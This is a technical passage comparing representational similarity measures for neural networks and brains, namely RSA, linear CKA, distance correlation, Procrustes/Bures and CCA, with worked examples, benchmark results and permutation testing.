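Let K = RRᵀ be the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs in one network, and K′ the same table for the other network. *Double centring* subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. The result is HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/N. Subtracting each unit's mean across inputs before computing the inner products gives the same table.

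Linear CKA is the cosine between the two centred tables:

CKA = ⟨HKH, HK′H⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HK′H‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. Many papers write the formula in terms of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are related. HSIC is the numerator divided by (N − 1)², a factor that cancels because it also appears in the denominator when the formula is written this way.

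The link to distances takes two lines. If Δ is the RDM of squared Euclidean distances, then

Δ_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

K_ii is constant along row i and K_jj is constant down column j, so double centring removes both and leaves HΔH = −2HKH. Multiplying both matrices by −2 does not change the cosine between them, so CKA is also the cosine between two double-centred RDMs. Williams states this result for any kernel, with distances defined from the kernel by the same formula.

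Network A from the four-input example can serve as a check. The squared distance between a and b is 9. The mean of row a is 4.75, the mean of row b is 7.75 and the mean of the whole table is 6.375, so the centred entry is 9 − 4.75 − 7.75 + 6.375 = 2.875. Multiplying by −½ gives −1.44. Subtracting each unit's mean from its activations turns a into (−1, −0.75) and b into (2, −0.75), and their inner product is also −1.44.

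Doing this for both networks gives a CKA of 0.47. From the same squared distances, the plain cosine was 0.72, the Pearson correlation 0.18 and the Spearman correlation 0.09.

### Why a plain correlation gives a different number

Pearson's correlation also subtracts a mean, but only one, the average of all the off-diagonal distances. If one input lies far from all the others, its N − 1 distances stay large after this subtraction, and each affects the correlation. Double centring moves most of that excess into a single diagonal entry, because the diagonal of HKH holds each input's squared distance from the average of all inputs. RSA leaves out the diagonal, but CKA keeps it because centring makes it nonzero.

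Spearman's correlation differs further, since it uses only the ranks.

The scores can differ widely even with three inputs. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 coincide in the first network and input 3 lies at distance 1 from them, so the squared distances for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) are 0, 1 and 1. In the second network, input 3 lies halfway between the other two, and the squared distances are 4, 1 and 1. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both −1, because the closest pair in one network is the most distant pair in the other. The plain cosine is 1/3, which Williams notes is the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. CKA is 0. It can never be negative, because its numerator equals the sum of the squared dot products between each centred unit of one network and each centred unit of the other.

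The rsatoolbox documentation describes its whitened cosine as "exactly equivalent" to linear CKA. Whitening corrects for distances that share an input, and CKA makes the same correction implicitly, through double centring. With N inputs and equal, independent noise, the matrix V used for whitening has a variance of N/2 for all distances rising together, N/4 for single inputs moving away from or towards the rest, and ½ for every other pattern. Double centring multiplies the squared size of these patterns by 2/N, 4/N and 2, the reciprocals of those variances, so it has the same effect as weighting by V⁻¹. The toolbox uses the centred form to avoid inverting V, which has 4,950 rows for 100 inputs.

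### Other measures built in two steps

Several other measures also build one matrix per network and compare the matrices. The last column gives their scores for networks A and B.

| Measure | Inner function | Centring | Outer function | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA with a cosine | Squared Euclidean distance | None | Cosine, without the diagonal | 0.72 |
| Linear CKA | Inner product | Rows and columns | Cosine | 0.47 |
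| Gaussian CKA | Gaussian kernel | Rows and columns | Cosine | Depends on σ |
| Distance correlation, squared | Euclidean distance | Rows and columns | Cosine | 0.60 |
| Norm of the matrix difference | Inner product | None | ‖K − K′‖ | 25.5 |
| Normalized Bures similarity | Inner product | Rows and columns | tr[(K^½ K′ K^½)^½] / √(tr K · tr K′) | 0.70 |

In the last row, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, K^½ is the matrix that gives K when multiplied by itself, and K and K′ are already centred.

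*Distance correlation* comes from statistics, where it is used to test whether two sets of variables depend on each other. It differs from linear CKA only in using plain distances instead of squared ones, which raises the score for A and B from 0.47 to 0.60. The formula gives the square of the distance correlation, so a paper that reports the unsquared value would give 0.78 for the same pair. Klabunde and colleagues mark distance correlation as sensitive to uniform scaling, but under their own formula it is not, because doubling one network's activations doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

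The norm of the matrix difference is sensitive to scale. It is a distance, so 0 means that the matrices are identical, but comparing A with a copy of itself whose activations are twice as large gives 83.4. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) show in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that if both matrices are first centred and each is scaled to length one, CKA equals 1 minus half the squared norm of their difference.

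*Normalized Bures similarity* adapts a measure from quantum physics that describes how hard it is to tell two states apart. It starts from the same centred matrices as linear CKA, so the gap between their scores, 0.70 and 0.47, comes entirely from the outer function. In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives a version without centring, under which A and B would score 0.86.

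Gaussian CKA resembles Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological RSA. The distance that corresponds to a Gaussian kernel is 2 minus twice the kernel, which levels off for distant pairs much as it does above their upper threshold. Kornblith and colleagues set the kernel's width σ to a fraction of the median distance and got results similar to linear CKA in most experiments. Later work has mostly used the linear form. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a kernel built from each input's nearest neighbours, which changes the inner function but keeps CKA's way of comparing the two matrices.

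### What CKA gains and loses by fixing both functions

Papers that report linear CKA use the same inner and outer functions, while those that report RSA may not. The estimator for linear CKA still varies somewhat. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) and some other papers set the diagonal to zero and then apply a further correction, to reduce bias when there are few inputs.

The invariances are also known in advance. Linear CKA does not change under rotation, uniform scaling or adding the same vector to every activation pattern, since centring removes that vector. Correlation distance, the usual choice in RSA, is fully invariant to only one of these, uniform scaling.

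Linear CKA also takes little compute, because its numerator can be calculated from a units-by-units table. For 10,000 inputs and two layers of 768 units, that table has about 590,000 entries, compared with 100 million for an inputs-by-inputs table.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA can be interpreted as the average agreement between linear readouts from two networks. They consider a task that assigns a target number to each input, fit the best linear readout of those targets from each network, with a penalty on large weights, and take the inner product of the two readouts' outputs. Averaged over random tasks and normalised, this inner product is linear CKA. The targets are uncorrelated from one input to the next, so two pictures of dogs are no more likely to share a target than a picture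 of a dog and a picture of a lorry. Real tasks are rarely like this, so two networks could agree much more, or much less, on the tasks that matter than linear CKA suggests.

The first loss is the rank option. CKA depends on the sizes of the distances, and squaring them or not changes the score.

The second loss is that directions of high variance dominate. Let λ_i be the variance of R along its i-th principal component, up to a constant, and u_i the pattern of that component's values across inputs, scaled to length one. Kornblith and colleagues show that

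CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i λ′_j (u_i · u′_j)² / (√(Σ λ_i²) √(Σ λ′_j²)).

CKA weights each match between two components by the product of their variances. Suppose two networks share one component with variance 10, and each has 20 more components with variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. The shared component accounts for a third of the variance in each network, but CKA is 100/120 = 0.83.

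The effect can be moderate in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain activity between people looking at scenes, using both RSA with a Pearson correlation and CKA. CKA gave relatively higher scores in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and lower ones in early visual areas. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. Replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's in RSA changed the scores less, and the two versions correlated at 0.99.

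### Canonical correlation and Procrustes alignment

Two other popular methods fit a mapping between the networks' units. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each network's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Procrustes alignment rotates one centred representation as close as possible to the other and uses the remaining distance as the score. CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear map, while Procrustes is unchanged only by rotations and shifts. Both also have a matrix form. For layers of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation is linear CKA computed after giving each network uncorrelated units with equal variance. Harvey, Larsen and Williams prove that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the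 centred tables of inner products, so the Bures similarity of 0.70 between A and B is also the best overlap that any rotation could achieve. Unlike CKA, the Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality (the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third), which is useful for sorting many networks into clusters.

### The argument over linear maps

Kornblith and colleagues criticized variants of CCA, then the main tools for comparing networks, for ignoring every invertible linear map. Their criticism included the problem with layers that have more units than there are inputs.

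That case also drew on how networks train. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching or shrinking a direction changes what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starting weights also developed similar large principal components. A measure that ignores every linear map discards this agreement, because it would give two networks the same score whether they matched only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

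To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
| --- | --- |
| Five scores based on CCA | 1.4% to 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the normalisation) | 22.2% |
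| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median distance | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |

The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure identified layers well enough to pass. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most alike, which is plausible when the networks have the same design.

This was more an argument against CCA than for CKA in particular. Procrustes alignment and RSA with Euclidean distances are also invariant to rotations but not to all linear maps, so they avoid the same problem. The experiment included neither.

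### CKA's known weaknesses

Because CKA emphasizes directions of high variance, it can miss important changes in low-variance directions. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed a test of sensitivity to the removal of principal components. Deleting low-variance components could lower the accuracy of a classifier trained on the representation while barely changing CKA.

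Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that the opposite also happens, with CKA collapsing when almost nothing has changed. They compared a representation with a copy of itself in which some of the inputs had moved a long way in one direction. If only one of N inputs moves, then as the distance grows, linear CKA approaches

(d² / m) × √P / (N − 1),

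where d is the moved input's original distance from the average of all inputs, m is the mean of d² over all inputs, and P is the effective number of dimensions. For a typical input among 10,000 in a representation with 25 effective dimensions, the limit is 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved at all. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of distances would stay above 0.99, because the move affects only 0.02% of the pairs.

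Moving a single input changes CKA substantially only if the displacement is large, but a group of inputs can have this effect with a smaller one. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and shifted part of the data in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions quickly fell towards 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90% accuracy.

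They then took a classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to produce a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike and 85.4% after they made them look different. Tables shaped like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword gave accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with similar-looking layers, training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else, as their theorem would suggest.

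Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They urge caution mainly for models whose training the analyst did not control, such as those downloaded from the internet, and recommend using several measures. Outliers also distort CKA even when nobody has deliberately manipulated the network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* and related work found large blocks of late layers with nearly identical representations in very wide or deep networks. A follow-up study traced these blocks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

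Linear CKA is still used despite these weaknesses, which come from its formula, so adding more inputs does not remove them. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) uses high scores between late layers as evidence that they refine the representation very little, but warns that a high score does not mean one layer copies another.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, since *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA need not be high even when two networks are exactly aligned in a weaker sense. Scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the score. Suppose two networks represent the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance. The first has ten units for one feature and one for the other, and the second has the reverse. A linear readout could recover either feature perfectly from either network, and CCA restricted to those two dimensions would score 1, but linear CKA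 is 0.20. Removing the duplicate units would raise linear CKA to 1.

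## Experiments that vary the functions and compare the conclusions

Small worked examples show that changing the inner or outer function can change a score, but not how often it changes a conclusion. Researchers usually compare scores to learn, for example, which of two networks is more like a brain or whether networks become more alike with training. The answer can stay the same even if every score changes.

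Researchers can test how the inner or outer function affects a conclusion by changing only that function. More often they replace RSA with another measure, such as CKA, which changes the inner function, the centring and the outer function at once. If the conclusion then changes, they can't tell which of these changes was responsible. Khaous and Wisniewski change only a distance, which is rare.

### Changing only the distance

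Khaous and Wisniewski took their outside reference from phonetics. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, track how high and how far back the tongue is. They give each vowel a position in a plane, where the distance between any two vowels can be measured. The researchers measured formants from recordings of read speech in fifteen languages, which have from five vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). They scored 27 representations of the same recordings by how well the distances between vowels matched those in the formant plane. Their inner function was cosine distance for the representations and Euclidean distance for the plane, and their outer function was Spearman's correlation.

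| Representations | Median RSA score |
| --- | --- |
| The formant reference compared with itself | 1.00 |
| Eight pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Three sets of simple spectral features | 0.85 |
| Four neural audio codecs | 0.84 |
| Raw measurements of the first four formants | 0.76 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.50 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 0.33 |

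The untrained control networks already score 0.50, so the pre-trained models' lead of 0.047 over the spectral features is 9.4% of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect match. The raw formants include the two measurements that define the reference, yet they score below the spectral features. This shortfall can only come from processing choices, such as including two extra formants and using cosine instead of Euclidean distance.

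The researchers then switched one of the two distances between Euclidean and cosine. The switch is on the formant side in the paper's summary table but on the network side in its appendix. On the formant side, it would be a large change because the formant coordinates are standardised within each language, so cosine distance would depend only on each vowel's direction from the centre of the plane. A vowel just off the centre and a vowel at the edge in the same direction would be at distance 0 from each other.

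The switch hardly affected the order of the 27 representations: the rankings before and after correlated at 0.93. The lead of the pre-trained models grew from 0.047 to about 0.083, although the 95% interval for this shift includes zero. The order of the fifteen languages, ranked by their median scores, changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.43 between the two rankings. A claim that one model represents vowels better than another would therefore probably hold under a different distance, but a claim that models represent the vowels of one language better than those of another might not.

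Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether RSA and CKA respond differently to the number of vowel categories by comparing how steeply each changes as that number grows. They tried five configurations, which differed in how many dimensions they kept from each representation and in whether they included small sets of vowels. In four of the five, whether RSA and CKA differed significantly depended on the distance used in RSA. In one of these, CKA's slope was 0.0072 in both comparisons, because linear CKA does not require a choice of distance. RSA's slope was about 0.007 with Euclidean distance and 0.017 with cosine distance, so the two measures differed significantly only under cosine. In two other configurations, they differed significantly only under Euclidean distance.

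The choice of distance can also make scores sensitive to rounding errors. The researchers first computed cosine distances from averages stored in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In untrained networks, the averages for different vowels point in nearly the same direction, and the smallest cosine distances are around one millionth. Rounding errors therefore determined the order of those distances, and Spearman's correlation uses that order however small the differences are. Recomputing in double precision changed one score from 0.794 to 0.891, but no score at the layers the paper reports changed by more than 0.0066.

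Most evidence on the outer function alone comes from brain research. In a study of people looking at scenes, for example, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations gave almost the same pattern across brain regions. The two can agree less for networks that sort inputs into tight classes, as the example with ten classes showed.

### Tests with a known answer

When two measures disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is right. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt judged each measure by whether it tracks differences in how well classifiers perform on the representations. They compared CCA, CKA and Procrustes alignment, and found that these differ in which functional changes they detect.

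*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 measures, using 14 neural network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Its six tests establish ground truth in two ways.

Two tests compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' predictions. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. A good measure should assign lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy (the first test) or in their outputs for individual inputs (the second).

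The remaining tests rely on how the researchers built or trained the networks:

- *Label randomisation* compares networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or fully random ones.
- *Shortcuts* compares networks whose training data contained an artificial clue to the label, with the clue reliable to different degrees.
- *Augmentation* compares networks trained with different amounts of alteration to their inputs.
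- *Layer order* checks whether neighbouring layers of one network are more similar than distant ones.

In the label, shortcut and augmentation tests, each group contains five networks, and pairs from the same group should be more similar than pairs from different groups. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every other pair. Random similarity values would score about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five. The other tests report a Spearman correlation, signed so that higher is better.

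For RSA, *ReSi* uses Pearson correlation as the inner function and Spearman correlation as the outer one. The table gives results for one network and dataset in each domain, in the order GraphSAGE (graphs), BERT (text) and ResNet18 (images).

| Test | RSA | Linear CKA | Distance correlation | Norm of the matrix difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy difference | 0.32, −0.23, 0.06 | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.42, −0.10, 0.31 | −0.16, 0.20, 0.09 |
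| Output difference | 0.63, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.51, 0.26 | −0.04, 0.24, −0.41 |
| Label randomisation | 0.42, 0.48, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.91, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.47, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.39, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.37, 0.57 |
| Augmentation | 0.72, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.79, 0.62, 0.83 | 0.93, 0.34, 0.45 |
| Layer order | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.65, 0.84, −0.33 |

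No measure ranked first for text, images and graphs alike. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. A measure that compares only each input's nearest neighbours did best for images. RSA did not stand out overall, but the researchers recommend it for graph networks if agreement with outputs matters most. It also scored highest of all 24 measures on the augmentation test in ResNet18.

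RSA did worse than CKA at detecting random labels in ResNet18, scoring 0.75 against 1.00, possibly because its outer function was Spearman's correlation. The test images belong to 100 classes of 50, so only 1% of pairs fall within a class. By the formula for two groups of distances, agreement about the classes alone would produce a Spearman correlation of only about 0.03. Networks trained on correct labels might therefore share a class structure that barely raises the Spearman correlation between them. Rerunning the test with Pearson's correlation would show whether the outer function is the reason, but the researchers left variations within a measure to future work.

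Their table nevertheless contains some comparisons that come close to changing one step alone. Linear CKA and distance correlation differ only in whether they square the distances. Across the 18 results in the table, this choice changes the score by 0.06 on average and by 0.23 at most. Switching from RSA to linear CKA alters every step and changes the score by 0.10 on average.

In *ReSi*, distance correlation and the norm of the matrix difference both start from Euclidean distances, but only distance correlation centres them and corrects for overall scale. Their scores differ by 0.36 on average. The norm is much worse at ordering the layers of ResNet18, but much better at detecting random labels in the graph and text networks. This is probably because training on random labels changes how widely a network spreads its activations, which affects the norm but not distance correlation. Procrustes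 alignment behaves similarly. For BERT, its score on random labels is 0.86, but falls to 0.49 if the analyst first scales both representations to the same size.

Squaring the distances had little effect in these cases, but discarding their overall scale had a large one. Most outer functions used in RSA discard the scale, so the usual debate over Pearson's and Spearman's correlations leaves out the larger choice of whether to keep it.

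### New measures on the same tests

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turned the centred matrices from CKA and distance correlation into transition probabilities for a random walk between inputs. Raising such a matrix to a power describes several steps of the walk, so it compares inputs through chains of similar inputs as well as directly. Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives one matrix for a whole network, which they compared with another network's.

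They ran both versions on the prediction tests from *ReSi*. Every column of the table except the one for outputs shows how well each measure tracks accuracy differences.

| Measure | BERT | SmolLM2 | SmolLM2, outputs | ResNet18 | VGG11 | VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
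| CKA, several steps | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| CKA, several layers | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Distance correlation, several layers | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Taking several steps, which changes the matrix but keeps CKA's way of comparing matrices, barely changed the results. Combining layers had a much larger effect and gave the best scores for several networks. The comparison may favor combining layers, however, because Khandait and Gerken chose the layers that worked best for each test, using layers from across the whole network for the accuracy test and only the deepest ones for the output test. The older measures always used the last hidden layer.

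These rankings are unstable, even between networks that share a design and differ only in depth. Of the 24 older measures, RSA was the best at tracking accuracy differences in VGG11 and the worst in VGG19, with the same inner and outer functions in both. With 45 pairs, a correlation below about 0.29 is not significantly different from zero by the usual test, and the real threshold is higher because the pairs all come from ten networks and are not independent. The ranking of measures on a single network can therefore be largely luck.

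Khandait and Gerken also used the hardest test from the 2021 paper by Ding and colleagues, which measures how closely similarity between BERT models correlates with their accuracy on two unusual kinds of text. CKA, Procrustes alignment and a version of CCA gave correlations of at most 0.24. CKA with several layers gave 0.41 for one kind and 0.20 for the other.

### Agreement with behaviour

The prediction tests compare networks that are nearly the same. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 much more varied vision networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained copies of some designs. The images came from 20 datasets, some with altered versions of familiar pictures, such as silhouettes, and others with new tasks, such as telling flowers apart.

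The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each network and compared the classifiers' decisions in several ways, such as by checking whether two networks made mistakes on the same images. This gave a table of behavioural similarity between every pair of networks. Each representational measure gave another table for the same pairs, which they correlated with the behavioural one. The procedure resembles RSA, but with whole networks in place of inputs.

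| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA (correlation distance, Kendall's tau) | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction of one network's units from another's | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural measures agreed well with one another, at 0.85 on average. The representational measures agreed less, at 0.58, so the choice among them matters more.

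The high-scoring measures are stricter about which representations count as equivalent, but linear prediction can fit a flexible mapping between very different ones. Bo and colleagues found that it could predict the activations of untrained networks from those of trained networks, so it distinguishes poorly between the two.

The distinction between trained and untrained networks probably accounts for much of the ranking. Bo and colleagues measured how well each method separates the two groups with d′, the gap between two groups divided by their spread. Procrustes alignment averaged 3.73, while CCA and linear prediction averaged 0.57 and 0.55. Behaviour also separates trained from untrained networks clearly, so any measure that does the same will correlate with it. A measure could score high this way and still be poor at comparing two trained networks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they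 tested mainly coarse distinctions.

The corresponding figures from *ReSi* are much lower. Among ten copies of ResNet18 that differed only in their seed, the correlation between similarity and differences in output was 0.24 for Procrustes alignment, 0.30 for linear CKA and 0.12 for RSA. The two projects measured behaviour differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But RSA scored lower than the other two measures in both projects, and neither project shows whether the inner or the outer function causes this.

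The behavioural results also depend on the linear classifier. If later processing uses a few particular units instead of all of them, a measure that matches individual units might agree with behaviour better than Procrustes alignment does.

### Which network looks most like a brain

Researchers rank artificial networks by their similarity to brain recordings and use the rankings to argue about what the brain computes, so the choice of measure matters in practice. Soni and colleagues (2024), a team that includes three of the behavioural comparison's four authors, found that different measures rank the networks inconsistently. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) cites their work as evidence that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike, and traces the disagreement to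 what each measure ignores.

Rankings can also disagree when they are based on different data. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined networks on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares vision networks with brain recordings and human behaviour. Across networks, the correlations between neural and behavioural scores were low and sometimes negative. The two kinds of score used different data as well as different measures, so changing the inner or outer function would not necessarily make the rankings agree.

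### A finding that survived a change of measure

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested an earlier finding by Jones and colleagues that adversarially robust networks have highly similar representations even when their designs differ. A network is adversarially robust if tiny changes to an image, chosen to cause an error, do not alter its answer. The earlier evidence came from linear CKA and one large collection of images, ImageNet.

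The new study added three measures: Procrustes alignment, Jaccard similarity and a topological measure. Jaccard similarity compares the ten nearest neighbours of each input in the two networks. The topological measure compares properties such as which clusters of points connect at a given distance. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness under all four measures, although some gave lower absolute similarity than the original work had.

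The result did not hold up on other data. For networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet or on the small images of CIFAR-10, CKA, Procrustes alignment and the topological measure showed no significant relation between robustness and similarity, though Jaccard similarity still did. So the training data mattered more than the measure in this study, but on the smaller datasets the choice between Jaccard similarity and CKA would still have changed a researcher's conclusion.

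The measures also produced conflicting results when the researchers divided the ImageNet pictures by whether two networks gave the same answer. By the three global measures, the networks' representations were more similar for pictures on which their answers differed. Jaccard similarity was slightly higher for pictures on which their answers matched.

### Changing the inputs instead

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of conditions matters more than the choice of measure. Their main evidence comes from English, where the pre-trained speech model HuBERT has a lead over a standard set of spectral features. They drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes and recomputed the lead for each set.

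| Vowel categories in the set | Average lead of HuBERT | Standard deviation between sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | none |

The average lead is almost the same at every set size, but the lead varies widely among individual small sets. The average difference of 0.146 mentioned earlier is between two sets of five vowels. If the leads followed a bell curve, the spectral features would lead in about a third of the five-vowel sets. Restricting the sets to the spread found in real languages reduced the variation by only a fifth.

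Part of the improvement with size comes from overlap between the sets. Two random sets of 20 vowels out of 28 share about 14 on average, whereas two sets of five share about one, so large sets resemble each other regardless of the networks. The table therefore doesn't show that 20 conditions would be enough in a domain with thousands to choose from.

The comparison with other choices is also closer than the figure of 0.146 suggests. For sets of 14 vowels, the middle half of the leads spans 10.7% of the scale from untrained networks to a perfect match. Changing the distance moved the lead of pre-trained models by 7.2% of the scale, with a 95% interval from −5.4% to 16.5%, which includes 10.7%. The vowel result also comes from one language and the distance result from fifteen, so their uncertainties are not directly comparable. The evidence is strong that the choice of vowels matters most in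 small sets, but it is not clear that it matters more than the distance in larger ones.

Grouping the inputs more coarsely also raises the scores of weak representations more than those of strong ones. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the average score by 0.077, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. As a result, the lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Merging categories just to get more reliable averages would therefore make training look less important.

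Leaving out very short vowel recordings, a common precaution, also had uneven effects. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum length from zero to 100 milliseconds shrank their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Checking which vowels the filter removed most often was meant to predict such effects, but the check's correlation with them across the fifteen languages was only 0.12.

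The choice of layer can be just as important. Analysts often report each network's best-scoring layer, so a 25-layer network's result is the best of 25 scores, while a set of spectral features has only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this selection accounts for 46% of the reported margin in their speech data. They repeated the test with simple computer-generated shapes whose true similarities they knew exactly. With the best layers, the vision network ResNet-50 scored 0.731 on average and raw pixels scored 0.693. At a fixed relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605, and raw pixels scored higher than all three trained networks.

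### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of measures. RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment all compare the overall geometry of the points, and Khaous and Wisniewski found that they order 27 representations in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The four measures in the robustness study by Klabunde and colleagues ignore the same transformations. Bo and colleagues also included CCA, linear prediction and methods that match individual units, and found much lower average agreement between measures. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that many popular measures are closely related. Replacing one measure with a closely related one is a weak test of whether a conclusion depends on the measure.

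Agreement between measures also depends on the range of systems compared. The 27 speech representations include 11 controls: the nine untrained networks and the image model at two frame rates. If two measures both ranked all 11 controls below the other 16, but their orderings were uncorrelated within each group, their overall rankings would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.73. When Khaous and Wisniewski left out the controls, agreement fell from 0.97 to 0.87 between RSA and CKA, and from 0.94 to 0.78 between CKA and Procrustes alignment. On English alone, agreement between RSA and Procrustes alignment was 0.64 for the remaining 16. Almost any reasonable measure can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but published comparisons usually involve several trained networks with similar scores.

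The same effect may explain why changing the distance measure altered the order of languages much more than the order of models. The models ranged from an image network never trained on speech to systems trained on large amounts of it. The languages had no such extremes, and some had very few vowels. The five Spanish vowels form ten pairs, so Spearman's correlation can only change in steps of 0.012, and four models tied.

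Finally, studies differ in what they count as a change, which affects how much the inner function appears to matter. Switching between Euclidean and cosine distance barely changed the order of models, but it increased one group's lead by 77% and reversed four of five conclusions about how RSA compares with CKA. A reader who saw only the order would conclude that the inner function hardly matters.

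## Separating a score from chance

An RSA score means little until the analyst knows what other scores were possible. With five inputs, two unrelated networks could easily score 0.4. With 100 inputs they rarely would, but two networks with random weights still might, because both receive the same pictures. If one of the two systems is a brain recorded with a noisy scanner, 0.4 may be close to the best score any model could get.

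### Why the ordinary p-value is wrong

Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to a correlation. This is the probability that unrelated data would produce a correlation at least that strong. The calculation assumes that the entries in each list are independent, but the distances are not, because they all come from the same inputs. For 100 inputs, the calculation treats the 4,950 distances as separate observations, which implies that chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 1/√4949, or 0.014.

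In an extreme case, all the patterns in each network are at right angles to one another and differ only in length. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between inputs i and j is then a_i + a_j, where a_i is the squared length of pattern i. The 100 squared lengths therefore determine all 4,950 squared distances, and the Pearson correlation between two such RDMs is exactly the correlation between the two lists of squared lengths. Its standard deviation under chance is 1/√99, or 0.10, seven times the figure the software uses. The software would give a score of 0.05 a p-value below 0.001, although unrelated networks would score higher than that about three times in ten.

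The software's standard deviation of 0.014 is about right if no input is generally further from the rest than any other. In most RDMs, some inputs are further from the rest than others, and this accounts for part of the variance. When it accounts for half the variance in each RDM, the standard deviation is 0.05.

### Shuffling the labels

The standard remedy is to estimate the spread of chance scores from the RDMs themselves.

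1. Compute the score between the two RDMs as usual.
2. Put the inputs of one network in a random order, and rearrange both the rows and the columns of its RDM to match.
3. Compute the score between the rearranged RDM and the other network's untouched one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say K.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (c + 1)/(K + 1).

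Adding 1 counts the real order as one of the possible orders, so the p-value can never be zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.005.

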